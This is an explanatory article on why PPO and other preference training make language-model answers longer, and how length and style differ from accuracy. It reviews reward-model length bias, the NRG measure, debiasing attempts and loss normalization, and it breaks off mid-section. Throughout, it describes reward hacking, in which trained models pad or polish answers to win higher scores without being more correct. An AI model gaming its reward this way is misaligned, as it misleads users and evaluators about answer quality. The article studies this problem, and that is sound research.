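# Longer answers after PPO training: how reward drives verbosity and style, and how to tell them from accuracy

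## How PPO training works, and how length, style and accuracy differ

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model in many small steps so that its outputs earn a higher score. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017, and developers later used it to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to give answers that people like. After this training, a model's answers are usually longer and often include headings, lists and bold text. People who compare them with the model's earlier answers tend to prefer the new ones, but the new answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since the extra text can add true statements, add false ones or repeat what the answer already says.

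### The training pipeline

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large amount of text. It can then continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) developed a version for one task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts, and later versions mostly keep the same order of steps.

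Before PPO, developers collect good answers to a set of prompts and train the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). PPO then starts from the SFT model. When researchers report that PPO lengthened answers, they mean that the answers are longer than the SFT model's.

Then people compare. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers gather tens of thousands of these preference pairs. Since no team of raters could judge every answer that a model produces during training, a second model takes over the job. This reward model reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number, *R(x, y)*. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects such numbers to the raters' choices:

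$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for those choices. If raters picked the longer answer somewhat more often than not, for whatever reason, a score that rises with length may fit their choices better than one that does not.

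PPO now trains the language model to produce answers with a high value of

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy in training, π<sub>SFT</sub> is the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the distance between probability distributions it uses). It grows as the policy makes its answers much more probable than the SFT model would have. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned to judge. They also tried different strengths. Under light optimization raters liked the summaries better. Under heavy optimization the reward model's predictions went on improving while the raters' real preference fell, until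 the two pointed in opposite directions.

The penalty can be quite weak. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that looked up answers with a web browser. They set β at 0.02 and stopped training the largest version at a divergence of about 12 units, so the penalty was roughly a quarter of a point. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an answer offsets that penalty if raters would choose it over the SFT model's answer 56 percent of the time.

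In each round of PPO, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A value network estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. The algorithm raises the probability of an answer's tokens when the outcome beats the estimate and lowers it when the outcome falls short. Clipping keeps these changes small. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion in one round (20 percent in WebGPT), moving it further in the same direction brings no extra gain. The updated policy then writes new answers for the next round. PPO uses a lot of memory because it has to hold four models at once: the policy, the SFT reference, the reward model and the value network (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

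### One score for the whole answer

The reward model's verdict arrives once, at the end. Stiennon and colleagues mention in a footnote that their reward model scores complete summaries and gives nothing at intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues write the same arrangement as an equation, with *T* for the last token:

$$r_t = 0 \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = r(x,y)$$

Without discounting, the future reward is therefore the same for every token in the answer, so a false sentence in a high-scoring answer gets credit along with the rest. In practice, the value network makes the credit less even, but it learns from the same whole-answer scores and has no separate information about which sentence was wrong.

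WebGPT shows how much detail can be lost when human judgments are reduced to a single score. Nakano and colleagues built a tool that let raters mark how well the references supported each claim in an answer and whether the claim was relevant, then give an overall verdict. The team used only the overall verdict in training, and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize more generally that a single score compresses many things people value, and that simple regularities, such as the link between length and high ratings, are preserved more easily than qualities like conciseness.

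A score for a whole text can reflect whether its facts are right. Stiennon and colleagues edited human-written summaries to swap who did what, and their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. But that model's input included the Reddit post being summarized. A reward model for open questions often has no source text to compare an answer with, so it can judge whether a claim is true only from what it learned in training.

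### Length, style and accuracy in one example

Length is the amount of text, in words, characters or tokens. Style is how an answer is presented, through headings, lists, bold text, emojis and tone, rather than what it asserts. Accuracy is the share of answers, or of claims within an answer, that are correct against a reference or other evidence. The three are easy to confuse. As an invented example, suppose someone asks which planet is the largest in the solar system.

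A short answer reads: "The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter."

A formatted answer has the heading "The largest planet" and six bullet points: "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. It is the fifth planet from the Sun. It consists mostly of hydrogen and helium. It rotates once in about ten hours. Its Great Red Spot is a storm wider than Earth. It orbits the Sun once every 29 years." The last claim is false. Jupiter takes about 12 years to orbit the Sun, while Saturn takes about 29.

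A repetitive answer reads: "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. Of all the planets in the solar system, the largest is Jupiter. No other planet in the solar system is as large as Jupiter. In short, if the question is which planet is the largest one, then the answer to it is Jupiter."

| Answer | Length | Style | Share of claims correct | Number of correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
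| Short | 9 words | One plain sentence | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 |
| Formatted | 52 words | Heading and six bullets | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 |
| Repetitive | 52 words | Plain paragraph | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 |

The formatted answer has the lowest share of correct claims but by far the largest number of them. Anyone who reports that training made answers "more accurate" has to say which measure went up, because added text can easily raise one and lower the other. Length doesn't indicate accuracy either, since the formatted and repetitive answers have the same number of words but differ on both measures.

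Measured accuracy also depends on the test. A benchmark that only checks for the word "Jupiter" marks all three answers correct and misses the error about the orbit. A grader who counts sentences instead of distinct claims would credit the repetitive answer with four correct claims, rewarding padding. The table also doesn't show whether the person asking had any use for the other five facts.

### Early reports of longer answers

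To limit the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but their PPO models still learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length as a confounding factor reduced the raters' preference for the new summaries but did not remove it. The reward model was also more biased towards length than people were. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for the larger reward model.

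The WebGPT paper reports no increase in answer length. Two years later, in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the WebGPT comparisons that OpenAI had released, then used it to run PPO on a version of Llama, Meta's openly available model. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which studied feedback methods on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model, has the most detailed early figures. SFT answers averaged 277.5 characters. PPO on human preferences raised the average to 683.1 after 40 training steps, and PPO on preferences simulated with language models raised it to 637.7 after 20. Human raters preferred the SFT model's answers to those of an OpenAI reference model 44 percent of the time, and the PPO model's answers 55 percent of the time. The same raters chose the longer of two answers 62 percent of the time and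 the one with a list 69 percent of the time. But the raw pretrained model, which wrote the longest answers in the study at an average of 950.5 characters, won only 6.5 percent of its comparisons.

One of the study's sample questions is "Who made Berlin?" The SFT model answered in one sentence, crediting the German people. After PPO on human preferences, the model wrote a short history of the city. Much of it was accurate, but it called Otto von Bismarck the mayor (he was chancellor). The model trained on simulated preferences wrote an even longer history and invented a Roman conquest and a Roman name for the city. The researchers acknowledged the fabrications and wrote that they were unsure whether training had improved faithfulness or knowledge.

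According to Singhal and colleagues, earlier work had noticed the lengthening but "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". This is slightly unfair to the summarization team, who did adjust for it. *AlpacaFarm* tested best-of-*n* sampling, in which the SFT model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, with no further training of the language model. With *n* at 128, the average answer was 680.0 characters long, almost exactly the PPO figure. Selection by the reward model could therefore produce the extra length in that experiment without PPO, which counts against the view that the lengthening is an artifact of PPO.

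### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

PPO is no longer the default. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and needs no separate reward model or sampling loop. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is closer to PPO but needs no value network, because it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

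Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change through published recipes. OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 used PPO. Llama 3 switched to DPO in 2024. Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1 in January 2025 and for V3.2 that December. In 2026, several developers began training specialist models and then teaching one general model to match their outputs.

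Recent papers differ slightly on how widely PPO is used. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says PPO has dominated, but that recent work favours methods like GRPO. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) still calls PPO the most widely adopted method and describes GRPO as increasingly used. By October, *WildTrace* (2026) described the typical recipe as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with GRPO in wide use. These accounts rely on what developers publish, and the makers of the leading closed models publish little about their current methods.

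So the PPO experiments of 2020 to 2023 describe an older generation of training. The problem they studied persists because DPO learns from the same kind of preference pairs, and Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking reports similar length shortcuts in DPO.

### Three explanations, four questions

Singhal and colleagues argue that answers get longer because PPO exploits a reward that favours length. The training loss may also lengthen some answers through the way it spreads reward over tokens, even when the reward doesn't depend on length. A more charitable explanation is that longer answers carry information readers want. All three explanations could be true at once, and their relative importance may well differ between models.

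Four questions help distinguish these explanations. The first is whether the added text is correct. If it is mostly true and not repetition, the charitable explanation becomes more likely. The second is whether human raters, and the AI judges that often stand in for them, notice errors in a polished answer. If they do not, a reward built from their choices will favor polish whether or not the content is correct. The third is whether researchers can correct preference scores for length and style, so that the remaining differences reflect content. The fourth is whether training can shorten answers without making them less accurate. If it can, the lost text was not needed for accuracy, and whether the fix was in the reward or the loss helps show where that text came from.

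## The view that PPO exploits a reward for length

Longer answers might earn a higher reward because they are better, so a reward that rises with length does not by itself show that PPO is exploiting length. Singhal and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *A Long Way to Go*, which remains the most detailed case that PPO raises the reward mainly by making answers longer.

The experiments started from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and used three preference datasets, all concerned with helpfulness. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open questions, which human raters compared. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that no person judged. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and it wrote the rejected one in response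 to an instruction such as a request for unhelpful output.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model, ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps and compared the result with the SFT model on 500 held-out prompts. They recorded the reward and a simulated win rate. The win rate came from AlpacaFarm, which uses OpenAI models, set up as 12 different annotators, to choose between two answers.

### How much reward comes without extra length

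Singhal and colleagues introduced a measure called non-length reward gain (NRG). To calculate it, they sorted the answers of both models into buckets by length, each 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the average reward of the SFT answers from the average reward of the PPO answers. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket *b* by the number of answers in it from both models, *n<sub>b</sub>*:

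$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b \left(\bar R_b^{\text{PPO}} - \bar R_b^{\text{SFT}}\right)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Dividing NRG by the overall reward gain gives the share of the gain that does not depend on a shift to longer answers.

In an invented example with two length buckets, the SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1. After PPO, the model writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The average reward over all answers rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. But answers of the same length improved by only 0.1, so NRG is 0.1, or 14 percent of the gain. The other 0.6 came from writing long answers more often.

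The real results under standard PPO were as follows, with lengths in tokens:

| Dataset | SFT length | PPO length | Reward gain | NRG | NRG as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The shift to longer answers accounts for nearly all of the reward gain on WebGPT, but a little under half on Stack. The SFT answers on Stack were already near the length limit, so PPO had little room to add text. Technical questions may also give a reward model more to learn from than length.

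The 2 percent figure is not very reliable, because the SFT and PPO answers on WebGPT and Stack differed so much in length that few buckets held both kinds, and only those buckets allow a comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the two sets of answers closer in length. The share was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack. Length still accounted for most of the gain on the first two datasets. The paper's introduction claims that on two datasets PPO's improvements disappear among answers of similar length, which is fair for WebGPT but overstated for RLCD, where about a quarter of the gain remained.

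### Training on length alone

If length explains most of the gain, a reward that measures nothing else should do almost as well as a learned one. Singhal and colleagues tested this by running PPO with the reward

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where *L* is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. An answer of exactly *L* tokens earns 1. An answer half as long, or half as long again, earns 0.5. Neither the question nor the wording of the answer enters the formula.

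They also tried a baseline with no reinforcement learning at all, in which the SFT model writes eight answers and the longest one is kept. The table gives simulated win rates over the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets:

| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
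| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The length-only reward matched the learned reward to within two points on every dataset, a difference that sampling error can easily produce with 500 comparisons. So, according to these annotators, a reward model trained on thousands of judgments had no detectable advantage over a formula that counts tokens.

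On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight baseline produced longer answers than length-only PPO (141 tokens against 118) but won fewer comparisons (48 percent against 56). The same happened on RLCD. The simulated annotators therefore can't just have been picking the longer answer, and PPO must have changed something besides length, even though the reward measured only length.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages PPO from reaching a target length by repetition, because the SFT model would rarely produce repetitive text. PPO may then have to reach the target with fuller descriptions. On WebGPT and RLCD, runs without the penalty produced much longer answers that won less often, which fits this explanation. It is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure how repetitive or informative the answers were. If it is right, PPO can exploit a crude reward for length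 and still produce text worth reading.

### Attempts to stop the lengthening

Singhal and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to see where the length came from. Four of the changes affected PPO itself:

- A stronger KL penalty, with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.04.
- Reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation.
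- A length penalty, which adds (1 − len/*N*)σ to the reward, where *N* is roughly the SFT model's average length and σ is a running standard deviation of the rewards.
- Omission of long answers, which replaces any answer more than 24 tokens above *N* with another from the same batch, so that PPO never learns from it.

Three more changed how the reward model learned:

- Balancing, which discards preference pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one.
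- Augmentation, which adds pairs where an answer to the right question counts as better than an answer to some other question.
- Truncation, which keeps only the half or so of the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

The next table shows the average length in tokens after each change and the simulated win rate against standard PPO, where 50 percent means the two are equally good. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

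| Version | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 100, 42% | 59, 37% | 203, 42% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 94, 50% | 257, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 97, 43% | 250, 45% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 82, 41% | 249, 46% |
| Length penalty | failed | 72, 44% | failed |
| Omission of long answers | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Balanced preference data | no result | 82, 44% | 148, 57% |
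| Augmented preference data | 139, 49% | 112, 44% | 256, 58% |
| Truncated preference data | 141, 44% | 97, 50% | 244, 44% |

No change to PPO worked in every setting. In the runs where a change did work, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's and earned less reward than under standard PPO. When a length penalty or a cutoff kept PPO from lengthening answers, it often found no other way to raise the reward. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign of how much PPO relies on length. A badly tuned penalty could also disrupt training for other reasons, though they tried several variants and saw similar failures.

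In the paper's WebGPT experiments, reward scaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated annotators still chose the shorter answers 49 percent of the time. Standard PPO had added 130 tokens to the SFT answers, and about 100 of those made no measurable difference to the win rate. Both runs used the same reward model, so the algorithm's settings have a large effect on how much a given bias lengthens answers.

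The strongest evidence for the exploitation view comes from balanced preference data on Stack. PPO trained with this data produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and they won 57 percent of comparisons with standard PPO. The algorithm and the kind of questions stayed the same, so changing the preference data was enough to make PPO shorten answers instead of lengthening them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that PPO lengthens answers whatever the reward.

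The paper's appendix describes a similar case, a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores fell slightly as answers got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3, and PPO with this reward did not lengthen answers. The answers eventually started to look strange, though, so this reward also had shortcuts that PPO could exploit.

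### Why the reward models favour length

The preference data favours longer answers only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 55.7 percent of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6 percent on Stack and 63.1 percent on RLCD. The reward models turned this slight preference into a strong one. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set. It averaged 0.55 on Stack, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.72 on WebGPT, whose labels favour length the least.

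So the imbalance in the data can't be the whole cause, and the balancing experiments support this. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, which fell from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5 percent to 52.6, close to chance. Apparently a model of this size could learn little from the WebGPT comparisons besides length. Stack was the only dataset where balancing removed the correlation and left a usable reward model, with 61.9 percent accuracy.

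To find out how the bias arises, the researchers followed individual preference pairs through training. After each pass over the data, they recorded the reward model's confidence in each pair, meaning the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. For most pairs this stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. When the researchers grouped the pairs by average confidence, the share in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily with confidence. In most pairs that the model got confidently right, the preferred answer was the longer one, while in most that it got confidently wrong, the preferred answer was the shorter one and the model had scored the longer one higher.

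Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, has an outsized influence on the reward model, which learns little from the harder pairs. The pattern fits that account but doesn't prove it, because any reward model that scored by length would produce the same pattern, whatever the cause. Removing the easy pairs still left a correlation with length of 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

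The researchers also ran DPO on the same data. The average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. This growth without PPO suggests that the preference data is a source of the bias.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument in causal terms. In its diagram, the qualities that make an answer good cause people to prefer it. Length is a confounder that correlates with those qualities, perhaps because of a common cause or because the annotators leaned towards long answers. A reward model can then use length as a substitute for the qualities. Held-out pairs don't expose this mistake because they come from the same source and contain the same correlation. PPO then produces new answers in which length and quality no longer go together, and the reward model scores them too highly.

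Shen and colleagues assumed the diagram without estimating its parts from data, and they based a remedy on it. They trained two reward models together and combined their scores, so that the larger model would learn less of what the smaller one already supplied. The smaller model, with 560 million parameters, received inputs with added random noise, which obscured the meaning but left coarse features such as length. They used only the larger model for PPO.

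With Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34 percent and PPO with the new reward lengthened them by 14 percent. Human annotators gave PPO with the new reward a 57 percent win rate over ordinary PPO, counting each tie as half a win. The sample was small, and the researchers acknowledge that their method reduces the bias but may not eliminate it.

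They ran ordinary PPO on three models with the same preference data, and answers grew more where the rank correlation between reward and length was weaker. For BLOOMZ, an openly available multilingual model, the correlation was 0.39 and answers grew by 2 percent. For Llama, the correlation was 0.26 and answers grew by 7 percent. For Alpaca, the correlation was 0.18 and answers grew by far the most. If PPO simply converted a length bias into longer answers, growth should have been largest for BLOOMZ and smallest for Alpaca. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the correlation is a poor guide to how much longer answers will become.

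Later work treats length as one example of a wider problem. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues use "feature-level exploitation" to describe training that amplifies surface traits associated with high scores but not responsible for success at the task. Training favours these traits because adding them is easier than improving the reasoning. Other candidates are stylistic features such as extra paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists alongside length.

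### What the experiments leave open

Singhal and colleagues' main experiments measured reward and simulated preference, not factual accuracy. The reward is itself suspected of favoring length, and the simulated preferences come from AI judges that may have the same bias. The researchers acknowledge the judges' possible bias and therefore give the win rates less weight. Their results support the claim that PPO raised the reward largely through length, but don't show whether the added sentences were true.

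One of the paper's sample answers shows how much these measures can miss. The question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but went on for a paragraph and wrongly attributed the separation to a magnetic force between the two metals. The magnet actually attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium behind. Checking only the chosen option would therefore show an improvement that might disappear if every claim were checked.

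A related limitation is that NRG attributes to length everything that changes when answers get longer, including any useful information in the extra text. If people wanted more detail and the reward model had learned this correctly, PPO would add detail, answers would move into longer buckets, and NRG would be low without any exploitation. A low NRG is therefore expected whether PPO is exploiting a reward for length or giving people the detail they want.

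The correlations between length and reward are similarly ambiguous. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between the length and score of answers to the same question for six AI judges using a list of criteria. These are about as strong as the correlations for Singhal and colleagues' reward models. But writers who wrote more than twice as much as others scored no higher on average. Among answers to the same question, the longer ones covered more of the criteria.

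The charitable view is hard to reconcile with the results that go beyond correlation. A formula that ignores content matched the learned reward, balanced data on Stack produced shorter answers that won more often, and reward scaling on WebGPT removed most of the added text without measurable harm. Shen and colleagues found something similar for summaries of Reddit posts. When they dropped the KL penalty, the summaries became more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58 percent of the time. All of these comparisons rely on AI judges and on models that were small even in 2023.

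### Do newer reward models share the bias?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. One was an older model from 2023, based on the language model DeBERTa. The other four were close to the best openly available, and their developers had selected training data to avoid a preference for long answers.

The test used GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. For each problem the researchers had a small Llama model write many solutions, and took one correct and one incorrect. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two or three times the length, keeping the answer the same. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

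| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two were about equally long. It seemed quite capable when the correct solution was much longer, because it preferred longer solutions. The four newer models were worse at recognizing a correct solution when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, meaning that the effort to remove a bias toward length produced a bias against it.

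The "concise" correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so the concise condition compares two solutions of ordinary length. The verbose correct solutions averaged 477 words, but the incorrect solution was the same in both conditions. The test therefore does not show how often a long wrong answer outscores a short right one, which is the failure that would matter most if PPO were exploiting the reward. The rewriting may also have introduced clumsy or mistaken passages that a good reward model should mark down, so some of the drop may not be due to length.

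Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by editing the reward models' internal activations. They averaged each model's activations for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction before the model computed its score. Accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent for the AllenAI model and from 71.0 to 81.4 percent for Skywork-Qwen-8B, while accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed. For the DeBERTa model, accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, so its apparent skill had depended on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a possible side effect of such corrections, in which training shifts the model toward exploiting another bias.

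The newer reward models behave differently on open-ended prompts than on maths problems. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and measured the correlation between length and reward within each prompt, much as Singhal and colleagues had done with eight answers. The correlation was between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models and −0.06 for the AllenAI model, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. But the DeBERTa model, which had an obvious length bias on GSM8K, reached only 0.17 on AlpacaEval, so part of the difference between the studies probably comes from the prompts and answers they used, and not from better reward models.

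On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the correlations for the four newer models were higher, between 0.27 and 0.47. These are weaker evidence of bias than the correlations within a prompt, because they pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts may call for answers that are both longer and easier to score highly.

A weak correlation between reward and length may still matter if training optimises the reward for long enough. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes training two versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO instead of PPO. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of those that had given lower scores to verbose maths solutions. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter version's average answer grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and its score from an AI judge rose from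 77.2 to 90.6. The 4-billion-parameter version's answers also roughly doubled in length there. On AlpacaEval, its answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, but its judge score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

Rewards that don't come from preference data can have the same effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI grader checks one by one. Most of the criteria gave credit for including something. After training, judges given the rubric preferred the new answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers and rated the new ones lower on factual correctness and conciseness. Meeting such criteria was correlated with longer answers that contained more claims, but this doesn't show that the criteria caused the change.

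A different rubric can shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on a rubric for health questions averaged 364 tokens per answer, compared with 683 for the original model. The content of the reward evidently has a large effect on length, as the exploitation view predicts.

Li and colleagues attribute the doubling of answer length in their experiment to length bias in the reward model. But the GRPO loss they used may also have contributed, because it divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, which changes how strongly training discourages a long bad answer compared with a short one. The experiment therefore shows that answers can still double in length under a recent reward model, but not how much of the increase that reward model caused.

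## The view that the training loss itself lengthens answers

The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and its effect on length is easiest to see when there is no reward model. On mathematics problems, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward does not directly depend on length, although a longer attempt may be more likely to succeed. Yet answers often grow during this training too. In the best-known case, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, and its answers kept getting longer. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason, but in 2025 two teams argued that much of the growth may be a side effect of how the loss spreads one reward over many tokens.

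### Advantage and GAE

A token's advantage is an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected when the model wrote that token. Training makes the token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each token in a correct answer gets 1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58.

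PPO usually computes a separate advantage for each token with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Before each token, the value network predicts the final reward. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.4 after a token, the change for that token is 0.1. At the last token, the actual reward takes the place of the next prediction. GAE adds up the change at a token and all later changes, with later ones counting for less:

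$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here δ<sub>t</sub> is the change at token *t*, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a change at the end of the answer counts fully for every token. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, it counts about half as much for a token 14 places before the end, and less than 1 percent as much for one 100 places before. A lower λ makes training less noisy, but the final reward then has little direct effect on the early part of a long answer.

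### Dividing the loss by the length of the answer

PPO's textbook objective adds up one clipped term per token. GRPO's formula also divides that sum by the number of tokens in the answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divide by the number of tokens too, although PPO's formula does not. The practice is older than GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, where programmers pack text into blocks of a fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless. In reinforcement learning, answers differ in length, so the division gives them different weights.

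In an invented example, two correct answers have an advantage of 1 and two wrong ones have an advantage of −1. The table shows how much each token counts if the code divides by the answer's own length, and if it divides by a constant, here 1,000:

| Answer | Tokens | Weight per token, own length | Weight per token, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
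| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

When the code divides each answer's loss by its length, training discourages each token of a wrong answer only a tenth as strongly if the answer is ten times as long. This favours longer wrong answers, but it also favours shorter correct ones, because their tokens get a larger boost. Whether answers get longer overall therefore depends partly on how often the model fails.

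Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right.

They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, using competition mathematics problems and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Under both methods, answers grew as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. In a similar comparison on a small Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining, GRPO increased accuracy and length together. Dr. GRPO reached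 similar accuracy with less growth in length, so the longer answers under GRPO could easily be mistaken for the model learning to think for longer.

This is good evidence that the loss adds length, although Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO needs another explanation, which may well be that longer reasoning helped the model solve more problems.

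### Why λ matters

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that longer answers under PPO arise mainly from minimizing the loss, separately from any gain in accuracy. Their argument starts from the surprise at the last token, *R*, which is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction.

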